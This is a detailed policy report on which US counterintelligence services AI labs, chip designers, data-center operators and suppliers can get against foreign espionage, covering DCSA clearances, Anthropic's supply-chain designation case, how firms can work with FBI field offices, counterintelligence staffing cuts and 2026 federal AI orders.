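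The university's clearance, if it has one, doesn't cover the spin-out, which is a separate legal entity. The spin-out may also have reason to hesitate to ask for advice, since the person whose questions have become too detailed may be one of its investors. The clearance rules don't stop it from going to the FBI about that investor.

### Firms that could get more help than they know

A chip design company that often talks to the government, above all to the Commerce Department about export licenses, may assume that someone there is watching for spies. Export officials mainly want to know where the chips are going, and may have no reason to ask whether a recruiter has been writing to the company's design engineers. Feith argues that American chip companies are among the firms Washington should recognize as counterintelligence targets, because a foreign government that can't buy a technology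 will go after the people and designs behind it.

If the designer sells parts to the military, even through a larger contractor, it can ask which military counterintelligence service covers the program. If it has no defense business, it can ask the FBI. It can't extend a clearance to a manufacturer abroad, because the American program clears only companies organized under US law and located in the United States. If a foreign factory makes its chips, some of its most sensitive information will be outside DCSA's oversight, whether or not the designer is cleared.

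Suppliers to AI labs may also be targets, though they have even less reason to think of themselves that way. A data-labeling company hires people to write, rank and correct the examples that labs use in training, so its staff may learn what a lab is working on well before the public does. A foreign service that finds a lab too well guarded could reasonably try the supplier next, even if the supplier's managers think they run a staffing business. An American supplier can report a suspicious approach to the FBI, just as the lab can.

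The lab's clearance doesn't cover the supplier. A cleared lab could sponsor the supplier for its own clearance, but only for work that requires the supplier to have classified information, which ordinary labeling doesn't. A supplier based overseas can't be cleared under the program, and any American help would probably go to its customer. In practice, the lab can use its contract to require the supplier to promptly report unusual job offers, visitors or requests for data.

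### Anthropic and the supply-chain designation

A frontier lab with a Pentagon contract could be inside or outside the cleared defense industrial base. In 2025 the Pentagon's AI office made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Anthropic's court complaint of March 2026, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*. Such an agreement alone doesn't establish that Google, OpenAI or xAI holds a facility clearance.

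Anthropic's clearance is documented because the company went to court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists among the undisputed facts that DCSA granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic says in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that DCSA also cleared some of its personnel to the same level. This frontier lab was therefore formally inside the system that leaves out most AI companies, but the facility clearance does not show how many of its researchers were inside it too.

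In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes, after a dispute over the company's refusal to drop contract terms that prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The California court ruled on August 27 that the designation under one statute was unlawful retaliation. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other on September 25, with one judge dissenting.

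The surviving designation restricts purchasing. As described in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the statute lets an agency bar contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier to perform work for the agency. Those powers don't include cancelling a facility clearance or forbidding officials to warn a company about spies. President Trump's order of February 27 was broader but also concerned commerce. It directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and declared that the government would not do business with the company again. An FBI agent can warn Anthropic that a foreign service has approached one of its engineers without buying anything from the company.

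So the designation did not directly take away any of the six services, but it is a serious indirect threat to the clearance. A company keeps its clearance only while it needs classified access for government work. Once that need ends, DCSA can end the clearance after consulting the agencies whose contracts are involved. If Anthropic has no Pentagon contracts or subcontracts, the need would have to come from other government work.

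It is unclear how much classified work Anthropic still has. The company told the appeals court in April that Hegseth had cancelled its $200 million agreement. In the California case, the government argued that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and the district court attributed this to its own earlier order blocking the designation. DCSA also acts for many civilian agencies, so the need for classified work could come from one of them. But Anthropic warned that the designation could lead a federal supply-chain security council to exclude it across the government, which would rule out civilian agencies too.

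DCSA could also reconsider whether the company is fit to hold a clearance, since the rules require that a cleared firm not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests." Anthropic argued in its complaint that the government could not have issued the company's clearances if anyone had found it to be a supply-chain risk. An official who accepts the designation might use the same reasoning to ask why the clearance should continue. A possible answer is that the clearance decision tested something different, whether Anthropic could protect classified information, and that DCSA made it while the disputed contract terms were already in force.

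Anthropic said in the March complaint that the Pentagon was still maintaining the company's facility clearance. The complaint was filed six months before the appeals court ruled, so it can't establish whether Anthropic still has the clearance. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

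If the clearance were to end, Anthropic would lose its DCSA representative, its standing channel for reports and its eligibility to receive classified warnings as a cleared contractor. Its legal position would be the same as any other uncleared lab's, with the FBI as its main recourse. It would still have government contacts it could call. The California court found that the company remained in frequent contact with several agencies about Mythos, a model it had released to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, and cited news reports that the NSA had begun deploying it. Those discussions were about using Anthropic's technology, not protecting its staff from recruitment.

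It is harder to judge whether officials would be as quick to call Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported in September that the administration did not fully agree about the company, so some departments may be more receptive than others. A Pentagon memorandum had called Anthropic "hostile," and a company in litigation with the government may want its lawyers to review what it volunteers about its own employees. Either could slow an exchange that depends on trust, even if the law does not change.

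### Who can expect which service

The table rates the availability of the six services for each kind of firm. "Assured" means a standing arrangement or a public document provides the service. "Possible" means an agency may provide it if the firm asks or if officials decide to act. "Absent" means no American agency has an evident role toward the firm. The entries for uncleared firms are judgments based on the rules and each agency's responsibilities, not a record of what such firms have received.

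A clearance gives a firm training, a contact and a channel for reports, though not necessarily a reply. Even a cleared firm has no guarantee of a specific warning or an investigation, because both depend on what the government knows and chooses to do. Anthropic belongs in the row for cleared labs if its clearance still stands, and otherwise in the row below.

| Firm | General threat information | Training | Named contact | Assessment of reports | Specific warnings | Investigation | Position |
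|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company: cleared unit | Assured | Assured | Assured | Assured | Possible | Possible | Covered |
| Large cloud company: separate AI lab | Assured, public material only | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Outside the company's partial coverage |
| Frontier lab with a Pentagon contract and a clearance | Assured | Assured for cleared staff | Assured | Assured for contacts with cleared staff | Possible | Possible | Covered in part |
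| Frontier lab with a Pentagon contract but no clearance | Assured, public material only | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Eligible for help it may not know of |
| Young lab with no government customer | Assured, public material only | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Excluded by rule from DCSA support |
| Chip designer without a clearance | Assured, public material only | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Eligible for help it may not know of |
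| Data center operator with one cleared site | Assured | Assured for cleared staff | Assured | Assured for contacts with cleared staff | Possible | Possible | Covered in part |
| Data center operator without a clearance | Assured, public material only | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Eligible for help it may not know of |
| Data-labeling or other supplier in the US | Assured, public material only | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Eligible for help it may not know of |
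| Data-labeling or other supplier overseas | Assured, public material only | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Excluded by rule from DCSA support |
| University spin-out under foreign control or influence | Assured, public material only | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Excluded by rule unless it resolves the foreign control |

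## Asking an FBI field office for help

An uncleared firm that wants help against a foreign intelligence service will usually end up talking to the FBI. The bureau can offer a fair amount of help but is obliged to provide very little of it, and the most valuable help depends on whether someone in the nearest field office has the time and interest.

FBI offices are fairly easy to find. The bureau has 56 field offices and about 350 satellite offices, called resident agencies, according to the Justice Department's budget summary for 2027. In a 2026 video, Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, invited companies to use these offices. He said the FBI was willing to meet local companies, accept leads and provide assistance, according to Citizen Portal's *FBI official warns of AI-enabled 'virtual recruitment' that targets cleared workers* (2026), a machine-written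 summary of the video. The FBI has reached out to businesses before. In the 1990s, for instance, its ANSIR program emailed companies unclassified warnings about espionage.

### What the FBI offers

The FBI's firmest written commitments concern computers. In its September 2026 cyber strategy, the FBI promises to notify the target directly when it finds someone targeting a device, network or account. It also tells all field offices to prioritize direct relationships with local businesses so companies can report cyber incidents quickly. The strategy contains no similar promise for cases where a stranger befriends an engineer at a conference. Counterintelligence agents may well warn the engineer's employer, but that would be their decision.

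| What a firm may get | Who decides | Limits for an uncleared firm |
|---|---|---|
| Public threat bulletins and videos | Standing service | Too general to cover the firm's own situation |
| National tip line and online form | Standing service | No promised reply |
| InfraGard, a membership program | Standing program | Meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance | Standing nonprofit | Deals with cybercrime |
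| National Defense Cyber Alliance | Standing program | Serves cleared defense contractors |
| CISO Academy and Cyber Executive Summits | Standing programs, with the summits run through field offices | Meant for senior executives and concerned with cyber threats |
| Notice of a cyber intrusion | Standing commitment | Only if the FBI has spotted it |
| A visit or briefing | Local office | Depends on staff time |
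| A named counterintelligence contact | Local office | Can lapse when the agent moves |
| An opinion on a suspicious approach | Local office | No deadline, and perhaps no answer |
| A warning that a spy is targeting an employee | The FBI, case by case | Needs intelligence that the FBI can release |
| An investigation | The FBI, with prosecutors deciding on charges | Needs grounds to open a case |

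The membership programs are worth joining mainly because they let a firm's security staff meet FBI agents. InfraGard offers education, networking and information on security threats. An AI lab may not consider itself critical infrastructure, though a data center operator has a better claim to be. Membership doesn't give a company an agent who knows its business, and an agent from the cyber squad may have to pass a question about a suspicious recruiter to a colleague.

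The FBI can investigate a suspected foreign agent before it has evidence of a crime, but it needs that evidence to make an arrest. The two most relevant offenses are theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Both require the stolen information to be a trade secret, and federal law protects information as a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. For economic espionage, prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. A lab that leaves its training methods on an open company wiki may therefore weaken any later case over their theft, because it may not have taken reasonable measures to protect them.

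### What to do before anything happens

A firm should introduce itself before it has a problem. It can call the field office that covers its headquarters and ask for the counterintelligence squad, or for whoever deals with local companies. A resident agency may be closer, but a small one might have nobody who specializes in counterintelligence. For the first meeting, the firm needs only a single page explaining what it makes, which people and systems a foreign intelligence service would most want to reach, and whom to call at night.

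The firm should choose one person to manage its relationship with the FBI, and a deputy who attends some of the meetings. The FBI's strategy describes investing in relationships so that the bureau knows whom to contact when it has intelligence to share. A named contact lets an agent deliver an urgent warning without first going through the firm's press office. The contact should also keep a dated log of what the firm reported and how the FBI responded, because staff may change on either side.

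The firm and its lawyers should decide in advance what to report. The law firm Steptoe recommends setting internal escalation paths and rules for when to bring in outside counsel or law enforcement. It also suggests contacting law enforcement before there is an incident. Steptoe sells advice on these cases, but its point about rules is sound. Without them, a security manager who wants to call the FBI may have to argue over each report with a lawyer who would rather wait.

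The rules might require a report when someone offers an employee money for technical information, when a recruiter asks about unpublished work, or when an employee hides a foreign job. Lawyers should check how much personal information about employees the firm can voluntarily share. They should also separate facts from guesses in anything the firm sends, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agent is a crime, and even an honest mistake can harm an employee.

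Evidence can disappear while the firm is deciding whether to ask the FBI for help. The security team should save the original email with its hidden routing data, copy any chat messages before they expire, and keep access records for the employee's accounts. It shouldn't write back to the sender to see what happens.

Download records alone may not reveal a theft. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a 2025 report by the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes the case of Xiaorong You, an engineer who stole formulas for food-can coatings. Before leaving Coca-Cola in August 2017, she photographed files on a computer screen to get around security measures, then signed a statement saying she had kept nothing. At her next employer, Eastman Chemical, she uploaded company secrets to a personal account when she learned Eastman planned to fire her. A firm in Eastman's position should save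 records and restrict access before it tells the employee anything.

A jury convicted You in April 2021, more than three years after she left Coca-Cola. Few companies can wait that long to find out whether they have a problem, so a firm should ask early what it can expect to hear. Useful questions for a first meeting include:

- Who will take our call if you are away or transferred?
- Will you confirm that you have received a report, and tell us if you close it?
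- Can you tell us whether other companies have had the same approach?
- What could you tell us if one of us held a clearance?
- How should we reach you if we need to suspend an employee today?

An agent may not be able to promise much, but the answers will help the firm plan. If the office won't even say who covers for an absent agent, the firm should arrange its own source of advice for urgent cases.

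### The white-paper offer at an uncleared lab

Suppose an engineer at a lab with no clearance gets an email much like the one sent to the radar engineer at the Navy contractor. An unfamiliar consulting firm, which doesn't name its client, offers $2,000 for a short white paper on ways to train AI models more cheaply.

In his video, Rozhavsky described how a foreign intelligence officer pays a few hundred or a few thousand dollars for a harmless paper, then tries to get classified information or trade secrets from the writer. Citizen Portal quotes him as saying that someone asking for a white paper or consulting "is usually a foreign intelligence officer or one of their agents." That is probably too strong as a general rule, but it is a reasonable warning about unsolicited offers to people with sensitive jobs.

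The engineer first decides whether to report the email. No general federal rule requires an employee of an uncleared firm to tell anyone about it. The lab's own policies can require a report, but that duty is owed only to the lab. The sender may also give the engineer a reason to stay quiet. The Justice Department said that recruiters in the scheme behind the 13 fake consulting sites seized by the government in June 2026 used contracts and confidentiality agreements to look legitimate. They advertised on ordinary hiring sites, including Wellfound, which caters to startups.

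If the engineer reports the email, the lab's security team has to decide whether to investigate it. The team can ask whether colleagues received the same offer, check who registered the firm's website and when, and look for AI-generated photographs of the supposed staff. But a small lab may have only one security employee, who spends most of the week on passwords and laptops. That person could reasonably block the sender and do nothing more, and nobody outside the lab would learn of the approach.

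Next, the lab decides whether to tell the FBI. A cleared contractor must report suspicious contacts with its cleared employees to DCSA, but this lab doesn't have to report the email. Management may see little to gain from reporting one message, especially if the engineer ignored it. Reporting may mainly benefit other companies, because the FBI can connect the approaches only if more than one target reports them.

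An agent at the field office decides what to do with the report. The agent might call the engineer, ask an analyst to compare the sender's details with existing intelligence, or only file the email. The lab has no right to an assessment and usually no way to check whether one took place, though a manager who knows the agent can phone and ask.

If the FBI concludes that the sender works for a foreign service, it decides how much to tell the lab. It could confirm the suspicion, give a general warning, or say nothing to protect an investigation. Agents might ask the engineer to keep answering the sender under their direction. The engineer can refuse, and should talk to a lawyer before agreeing. The lab's lawyers represent the lab, so an engineer who has already sent a draft and taken the money may need their own lawyer.

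Investigators and prosecutors must also decide whether to act publicly. The affidavit in the June case alleged that the people behind the sites had conspired to bribe current and former officials, steal identities and launder money across borders. A bribery charge wouldn't fit if the target were an engineer who has never worked for the government. Prosecutors would need to rely on other crimes, such as identity theft or an attempt to obtain trade secrets. Requesting a paper based on public information may not be a crime at all. Even seizing the sites may not stop the approaches. In July 2026, FDD, a Washington national security think tank, reported that suspicious consulting sites were still targeting Western security experts.

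Much depends on the first person to notice an approach, as a more personal one earlier in the year shows. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), an account of a New York Times investigation, reports that a woman approached an engineer in Google's AI division at a New York gym. She said her hometown was close to his, and afterwards invited him to lunch not far from the hotel he was using. He became suspicious and told Google's security team. He later learned that she was most likely a spy. An employee of a ten-person startup might have had only a manager to tell, rather than a security team that could look into the report.

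### How the relationship goes wrong

FBI briefings often disappoint firms because they are generic. An agent visits, shows slides about Chinese talent programs and leaves, and the firm's researchers conclude that the FBI doesn't understand their work. A firm can recognize a generic briefing if the agent asked no questions about what it makes. It can request another, explain which technical details matter, and ask the agent to concentrate on the approaches most likely to reach its researchers. Parts of the briefing will still be vague, because the useful details may be classified.

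Firms also lose their working relationship with a field office when agents move. The firm emails its contact and gets no reply, or a new agent arrives and asks the same questions as the last one. In *Statement of Kash Patel* (Patel, 2026), the FBI director told senators in May 2026 that the bureau had moved 604 special agents from the Washington area to field offices since January 2025, which he presented as giving those offices more investigative capacity. The transfers could put more agents near a lab, but they don't guarantee that any of them will work on counterintelligence or stay with the same companies. The firm's best protection against turnover is its own log and a second contact at the office.

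A firm may send the FBI several reports and hear nothing back, or hear only requests for more records. The FBI recognizes this problem in cyber work, where it calls a steady, two-way exchange with industry essential. A counterintelligence agent has more reason to stay silent, since a careless remark could alert a suspect inside the firm. Silence may mean that agents are busy with the case or that nobody has read the file. The firm should at least ask the office to confirm receipt, and should never take silence to mean that the employee or outsider it reported has been cleared.

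Companies also fear the publicity an investigation can bring. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room at the company. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. IANS notes that prosecutors haven't charged him with acting for a foreign government, but press coverage of foreign spying now includes his name and OpenAI's. Executives who have watched the allegations about Nvidia reach Congress may be even warier of starting an investigation they can't control.

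The FBI pledges to protect cyber victims' privacy and data, and in trade-secret prosecutions federal law requires courts to take steps to keep the secret confidential. These measures help protect the technology, but they won't necessarily keep the company's name out of the indictment. A firm that is concerned about being named should raise this with the FBI before handing over any files.

Some firms worry that the FBI will investigate them. The FBI says that it "pursues the actor, not the victim," and that its cyber staff collect only what relates to the crime at hand. This policy statement is about cyber incidents, so a firm shouldn't assume it gives immunity for whatever agents find. In Patel's statement, the hostile foreign actors include corporations that profit by evading export controls. A chip designer that has found a suspicious buyer and a gap in its own export paperwork should have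 its lawyers review both before the first meeting with the FBI.

Suspicion can also fall on employees because of their ethnicity. Much of the public material on Chinese spying encourages this mistake by describing students, businesspeople and researchers as part of a national effort. A security team can then easily treat a call to relatives in Shanghai as evidence and overlook a colleague with no family abroad who has accepted a paid consulting job. Warning signs of this mistake inside a firm include a list of employees sorted by birthplace, or reports about Chinese-born staff that don't describe anything they did.

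In February 2022, after facing this criticism, the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a group of prosecutions begun in 2018. Matthew Olsen, then head of its National Security Division, said the name had helped create a harmful perception that the department viewed people with ties to China differently, though he maintained that genuine security concerns had driven its work. A firm can reduce the risk of bias by using the same triggers for everyone and by reporting conduct, such as copying files or concealing an outside employer. If it accuses an employee unfairly, it may lose that employee, and colleagues with similar backgrounds will have good reason to stop reporting approaches made to them.

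### Whether the squads have enough people

All of this depends on the field office having someone to send. Lucas (2026), in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, reported for NPR in October that the bureau's focus on violent crime and immigration had left other work understaffed. Raw Story's *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026) relays the figures. Counterintelligence squads in many field offices had filled only 50% to 60% of their positions, and in multiple offices the number of these squads had been cut in half. The figures come from five people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retribution.

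These people said that Patel hadn't specifically ordered the cuts. Bureau leaders had made their priorities clear, and field office heads had responded by moving agents and analysts off counterintelligence and leaving the empty posts unfilled. Losing analysts had made it harder to open investigations and interpret evidence. This may be the most relevant part of the report for an uncleared lab that has received a strange email, because an agent without an analyst can still visit but will struggle to say whether the sender fits a pattern.

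The Intercept (2026) cites an Immigration and Customs Enforcement disclosure, which the Cato Institute published in September 2025, showing that 2,840 of the FBI's 13,700 special agents (about 21%) were being redirected to immigration enforcement. A letter from the Office of Rep. Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, cites an October 2025 Washington Post finding that the share was nearly a quarter nationally and up to 40% in the largest field offices. According to the Daily Herald, reassignment data obtained by Senator Mark Warner count only agents who spend at least half their time on immigration.

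These immigration figures are about a year old and don't count counterintelligence agents separately. The FBI as a whole has also shrunk somewhat. Two people told NPR that it had over 650 fewer agents than in January 2025, and the Justice Department's budget table shows total FBI positions falling from 35,092 in 2025 to 34,442 in 2026. These national figures don't show how many counterintelligence agents remain in San Francisco.

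The FBI disputes the general picture but gives no staffing numbers, and it told The Intercept that it doesn't comment on them. In March, a spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the bureau maintained "a robust counterintelligence operation, with personnel all over the country," and cited a 35% increase in counterintelligence arrests in 2025.

Patel put the 2025 increase at 42% in his written statement to the Senate in May, but by July the figure was 53%. Legis1 (2026), a congressional news service, traces the higher figure to an FBI announcement a few days before a House hearing on July 15. The announcement also mentioned 113 arrests of foreign spies. Citizen Portal's *Presenter lauds FBI counterintelligence, cites arrests, removals and cyber takedowns* (2026), a machine-written summary of a government video, quotes a presenter who gave the same two numbers but said 113 spies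 were "neutralized."

The first two percentages cover the same year, so they should match unless the FBI updated its count or used a different definition. The 53% may cover a later period. If the 113 arrests are the total after a 53% rise, the earlier total was about 74, an increase of about 39 arrests nationwide. That would be a real improvement in enforcement, but with numbers this small, a few large cases could change the percentage a lot.

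Arrest figures also don't measure how much the FBI helps firms. Patel's examples include a former Air Force pilot accused of training Chinese military pilots and researchers charged with smuggling biological materials, as well as the Google engineer convicted over AI secrets. An arrest this year may rest on an investigation that a full squad opened several years ago. A warning that stops an engineer from answering a recruiter produces no arrest, so arrests could be low in a year when prevention went well. According to The Bulwark, FBI spy hunters under David Szady turned to this kind of preemptive work in 2002, after the bureau had begun moving resources to counterterrorism.

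DCSA's numbers are another reason to be careful with totals, because they show that activity and reporting can move in opposite directions even where reporting is mandatory. IANS reports that in fiscal 2025 suspicious contact reports from cleared contractors fell from about 32,000 to more than 22,000, while the incidents DCSA identified rose from over 2,700 to roughly 2,900.

The FBI's budget request suggests its leaders see some need for more counterintelligence staff. Patel asked Congress for $73.2 million and 154 more counterintelligence positions in fiscal 2027, partly to "shore up our capabilities," compared with 686 more positions to combat violent crime. Spread evenly, the counterintelligence positions would add fewer than three people to each field office, and the Justice Department's table lists them as only 79 full-time equivalents for the year.

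Prosecution capacity has changed too. In early 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to pursue the theft and illegal export of advanced technology. By the end of 2024 it had brought criminal charges in 25 cases. According to IANS, The New York Times reported on December 2, 2026, citing six people, that the Trump administration had disbanded the strike force. As recently as 2026, the law firm Steptoe was advising clients on the assumption that it was still part of federal enforcement.

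In response to the Times, a White House official cited enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions to protect American technology. The Justice Department also announced a Super Intelligence Task Force in November, but its stated purpose is to guard against the misuse of advanced AI, not its theft. Closing the strike force removes a team whose job was to bring the two departments together on these cases, though the FBI can still investigate and prosecutors can still bring the same charges. The remaining prosecutors may be short-staffed. People familiar with the Justice Department's National Security Division told CNN that many of its offices had lost at least half their employees.

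ITIF warned in November 2025 that government capacity was eroding. Its report is useful on how insiders steal technology, but it is weaker evidence on staffing than the accounts of NPR's sources, who described the squads directly and nearly a year later. Those sources are anonymous and may be unhappy with the bureau's direction. Still, the FBI has not released squad numbers that would contradict them, and its arrest figures could be accurate even if their account is true.

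The staffing reports are the better guide to whether anyone at the bureau will call a firm back. The call is still worth making, because offices differ and an introduction takes an afternoon. But since the office may not call back, the firm should be able to check a suspicious sender, warn its own staff and restrict an employee's access without waiting for an agent's opinion.

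## Other federal help open to firms without a clearance

An uncleared firm that gets little help from its FBI field office can try several other agencies. Most of their programs serve defense suppliers or deal with computer security, so they may not quite fit the needs of a lab worried about a suspicious recruiter. Even a small military contract gives a firm more options.

| Source | Who qualifies | How to start | What it can supply |
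|---|---|---|---|
| Military investigative services | Firms building something for that branch | Ask the program manager or contracting officer who handles counterintelligence | Potentially all six services, at the agency's discretion |
| NSA services for defense suppliers | Firms with a Defense Department contract or subcontract, or access to its nonpublic information | Apply to the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | Threat information, a contact and some warnings, all about cyber threats |
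| NSA work with AI labs | No published rule | No published procedure | Unclear, though the NSA mentions threats to people |
| Defense Department cyber program | Contractors whose own systems hold certain unclassified defense information | Apply online and sign an agreement | Threat information, analysis and some warnings, all about cyber threats |
| NCSC bulletins | Anyone | Download them | General threat information and material for training |
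| State fusion centers | Anyone may report | Call the center for the area | A local contact, some threat information and referral to the FBI |
| Framework under the June 2026 AI order | Developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities | Approach the government about a model | None of the six, judging by the order |

### Help that comes with a defense contract

The military investigative services are the closest substitute for DCSA's agents, and unlike DCSA they can open counterintelligence investigations. A firm doesn't need a clearance to work with them, but it usually needs a project for their branch of the military.

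The best person to ask is the official who manages the firm's contract. For larger programs, the military office in charge writes a protection plan that identifies the technology most worth guarding, and counterintelligence agents base their support on that plan. The firm can ask whether its program has such a plan, which agent supports it, and whether that agent will brief the project team. A subcontractor may have to ask through the main contractor, which could be reluctant to let a small supplier deal with the agents directly.

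Suppose a startup makes navigation software for warehouse robots and has an unclassified Air Force contract to adapt it for drones. If a stranger offers one of the drone engineers money for test results, the Air Force Office of Special Investigations has an obvious reason to look into it. If the stranger approaches an engineer who works only on warehouse robots, the connection to the Air Force is weaker, even though both products may share most of their code. The startup should explain that overlap when it first meets with an Air Force agent, who may not see it from the contract.

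The support may also end when the contract does. A firm with no military customer can still send these services a tip, but they will probably pass it to the FBI.

Companies and investigators seem to disagree about how well this works. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*, reported for the news site Nextgov in November that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies. Some executives called the assistance "often one-sided." Both groups have an interest in how the public sees them, and neither claim comes with a measure of how much help companies receive.

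The executives' complaint is plausible, though. An agent can accept a report from an uncleared manager but may not be able to tell that manager what came of it. Agents also work for the military, so their questions may concern the drone program when the company is more worried about its commercial product. A firm can reduce the problem a little by asking for an unclassified summary each time it provides substantial information. If it never gets one, it has reason to rely less on that office.

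The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center also offers defense suppliers free cybersecurity services. These include scans for weaknesses in internet-facing systems and a filter that stops company computers from connecting to known malicious web addresses. As of 2025, the center did not require a clearance and accepted any company with a Defense Department contract or subcontract, or with access to the department's nonpublic information.

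The Defense Department runs a separate Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program. Companies that join receive information on current threats, and the department's Cyber Crime Center can analyze malicious software for them. They apply through the program's website and sign a standard agreement on how each side will handle the other's information.

Until April 2024 this program was open only to cleared contractors. The department then changed its rules to admit any contractor that owns or operates an unclassified system holding "covered defense information," which includes technical data that the government wants protected. The change is a useful precedent for counterintelligence support because eligibility now depends on what information a company holds instead of whether it has a clearance.

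The test still leaves out many AI companies. A lab that sells the Pentagon an ordinary subscription to its chatbot may hold no covered defense information, in which case it can't join the program. A contractor that holds such information must generally report cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours, whether or not it joins.

Neither cyber program does much about an employee whom a foreign service has recruited. If that employee copies design files using their own password and carries them out on a phone, a filter for malicious websites won't detect the theft. The programs are more useful when an approach to an employee leads to an intrusion, for example when a fake recruiter sends an engineer a job description containing malicious software. A firm that qualifies should probably join both, but it still needs a contact to whom it can report suspicious approaches.

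### The NSA's work with AI labs

On December 8, 2026, the NSA said it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, Axios). Most of the agency's known help for companies concerns computers, so the mention of people suggests that the NSA may also share what it learns about attempts to recruit lab employees.

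The statement doesn't name the labs, describe what they receive, or give criteria for taking part, so a small lab can't tell whether it qualifies. The most likely starting point is the AI Security Center, which the NSA set up in 2023 to work with industry. A lab could ask whether the center passes on warnings about employees and, if so, whom at the company it would call.

Even a lab that takes part may get its warning from another agency. For example, if the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign officer discusses one of the lab's engineers, it may ask the FBI to warn the lab. The lab can speed up the warning by telling both agencies which of its managers, if any, hold clearances.

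A June 2026 presidential memorandum may help a firm argue for federal support. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memo directs agencies to protect leading AI models, and the data centers that run them, from foreign adversaries. A data center operator with no defense contract could therefore cite it when asking the NSA or the FBI for a meeting. But the memo instructs agencies and doesn't offer companies help, so an official could reasonably carry it out by helping only the five largest labs.

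### The June 2026 order on advanced AI

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed a separate executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order includes a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it doesn't describe any help for AI labs against spies.

The order is mainly about AI models that are good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of these abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), among others.

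A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can let the government use the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose them. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order says nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for new models.

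The framework addresses human espionage only indirectly. The government's access to a model is subject to appropriate protections, including some against "insider-risk." These appear to protect the model from misuse by people given access through the framework. They don't provide the lab with a counterintelligence agent, a briefing or advice about a suspicious email.

The order's section on crime directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and lists the laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. It doesn't list the laws on economic espionage or trade-secret theft, which prosecutors would be more likely to use against an engineer who sold a lab's training methods to a foreign government.

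The threshold would also be a poor way to choose firms for counterintelligence support. It measures what a model can do to computer systems, which is only one reason a foreign service might want it. A lab could be well worth spying on because it has found a much cheaper way to train models, even if it hasn't yet built one that passes the NSA's tests. And because the designation applies only to models, it can't cover a chip designer or a data-labeling company.

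The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators can cooperate on finding and fixing software flaws. An AI company that joins may make useful government contacts, but the order does not direct the clearinghouse to collect reports of suspicious job offers.

The detailed framework may go further than the order. The White House finalized the framework in August but hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

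*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that large companies had read the framework while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. If it includes an offer of security help, the small labs that most need that help may be the last to find out. A developer can ask for a copy when it first approaches the government about a model, and should ask whether participants receive any warnings about foreign intelligence services.

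### Warnings to a whole industry

Agencies find it much easier to warn an industry than a single company. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned American AI developers about distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies accused China-based AI companies of doing this to American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

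Distillation is a good subject for a public warning because the same method can work against any lab that sells access to its model. A thief can open customer accounts, send the model many questions and use the answers as training data, without recruiting an employee or breaking into a network. A lab that reads the warning can look for groups of accounts that send unusually systematic questions, and its security team can cite the agencies to get funding for this work.

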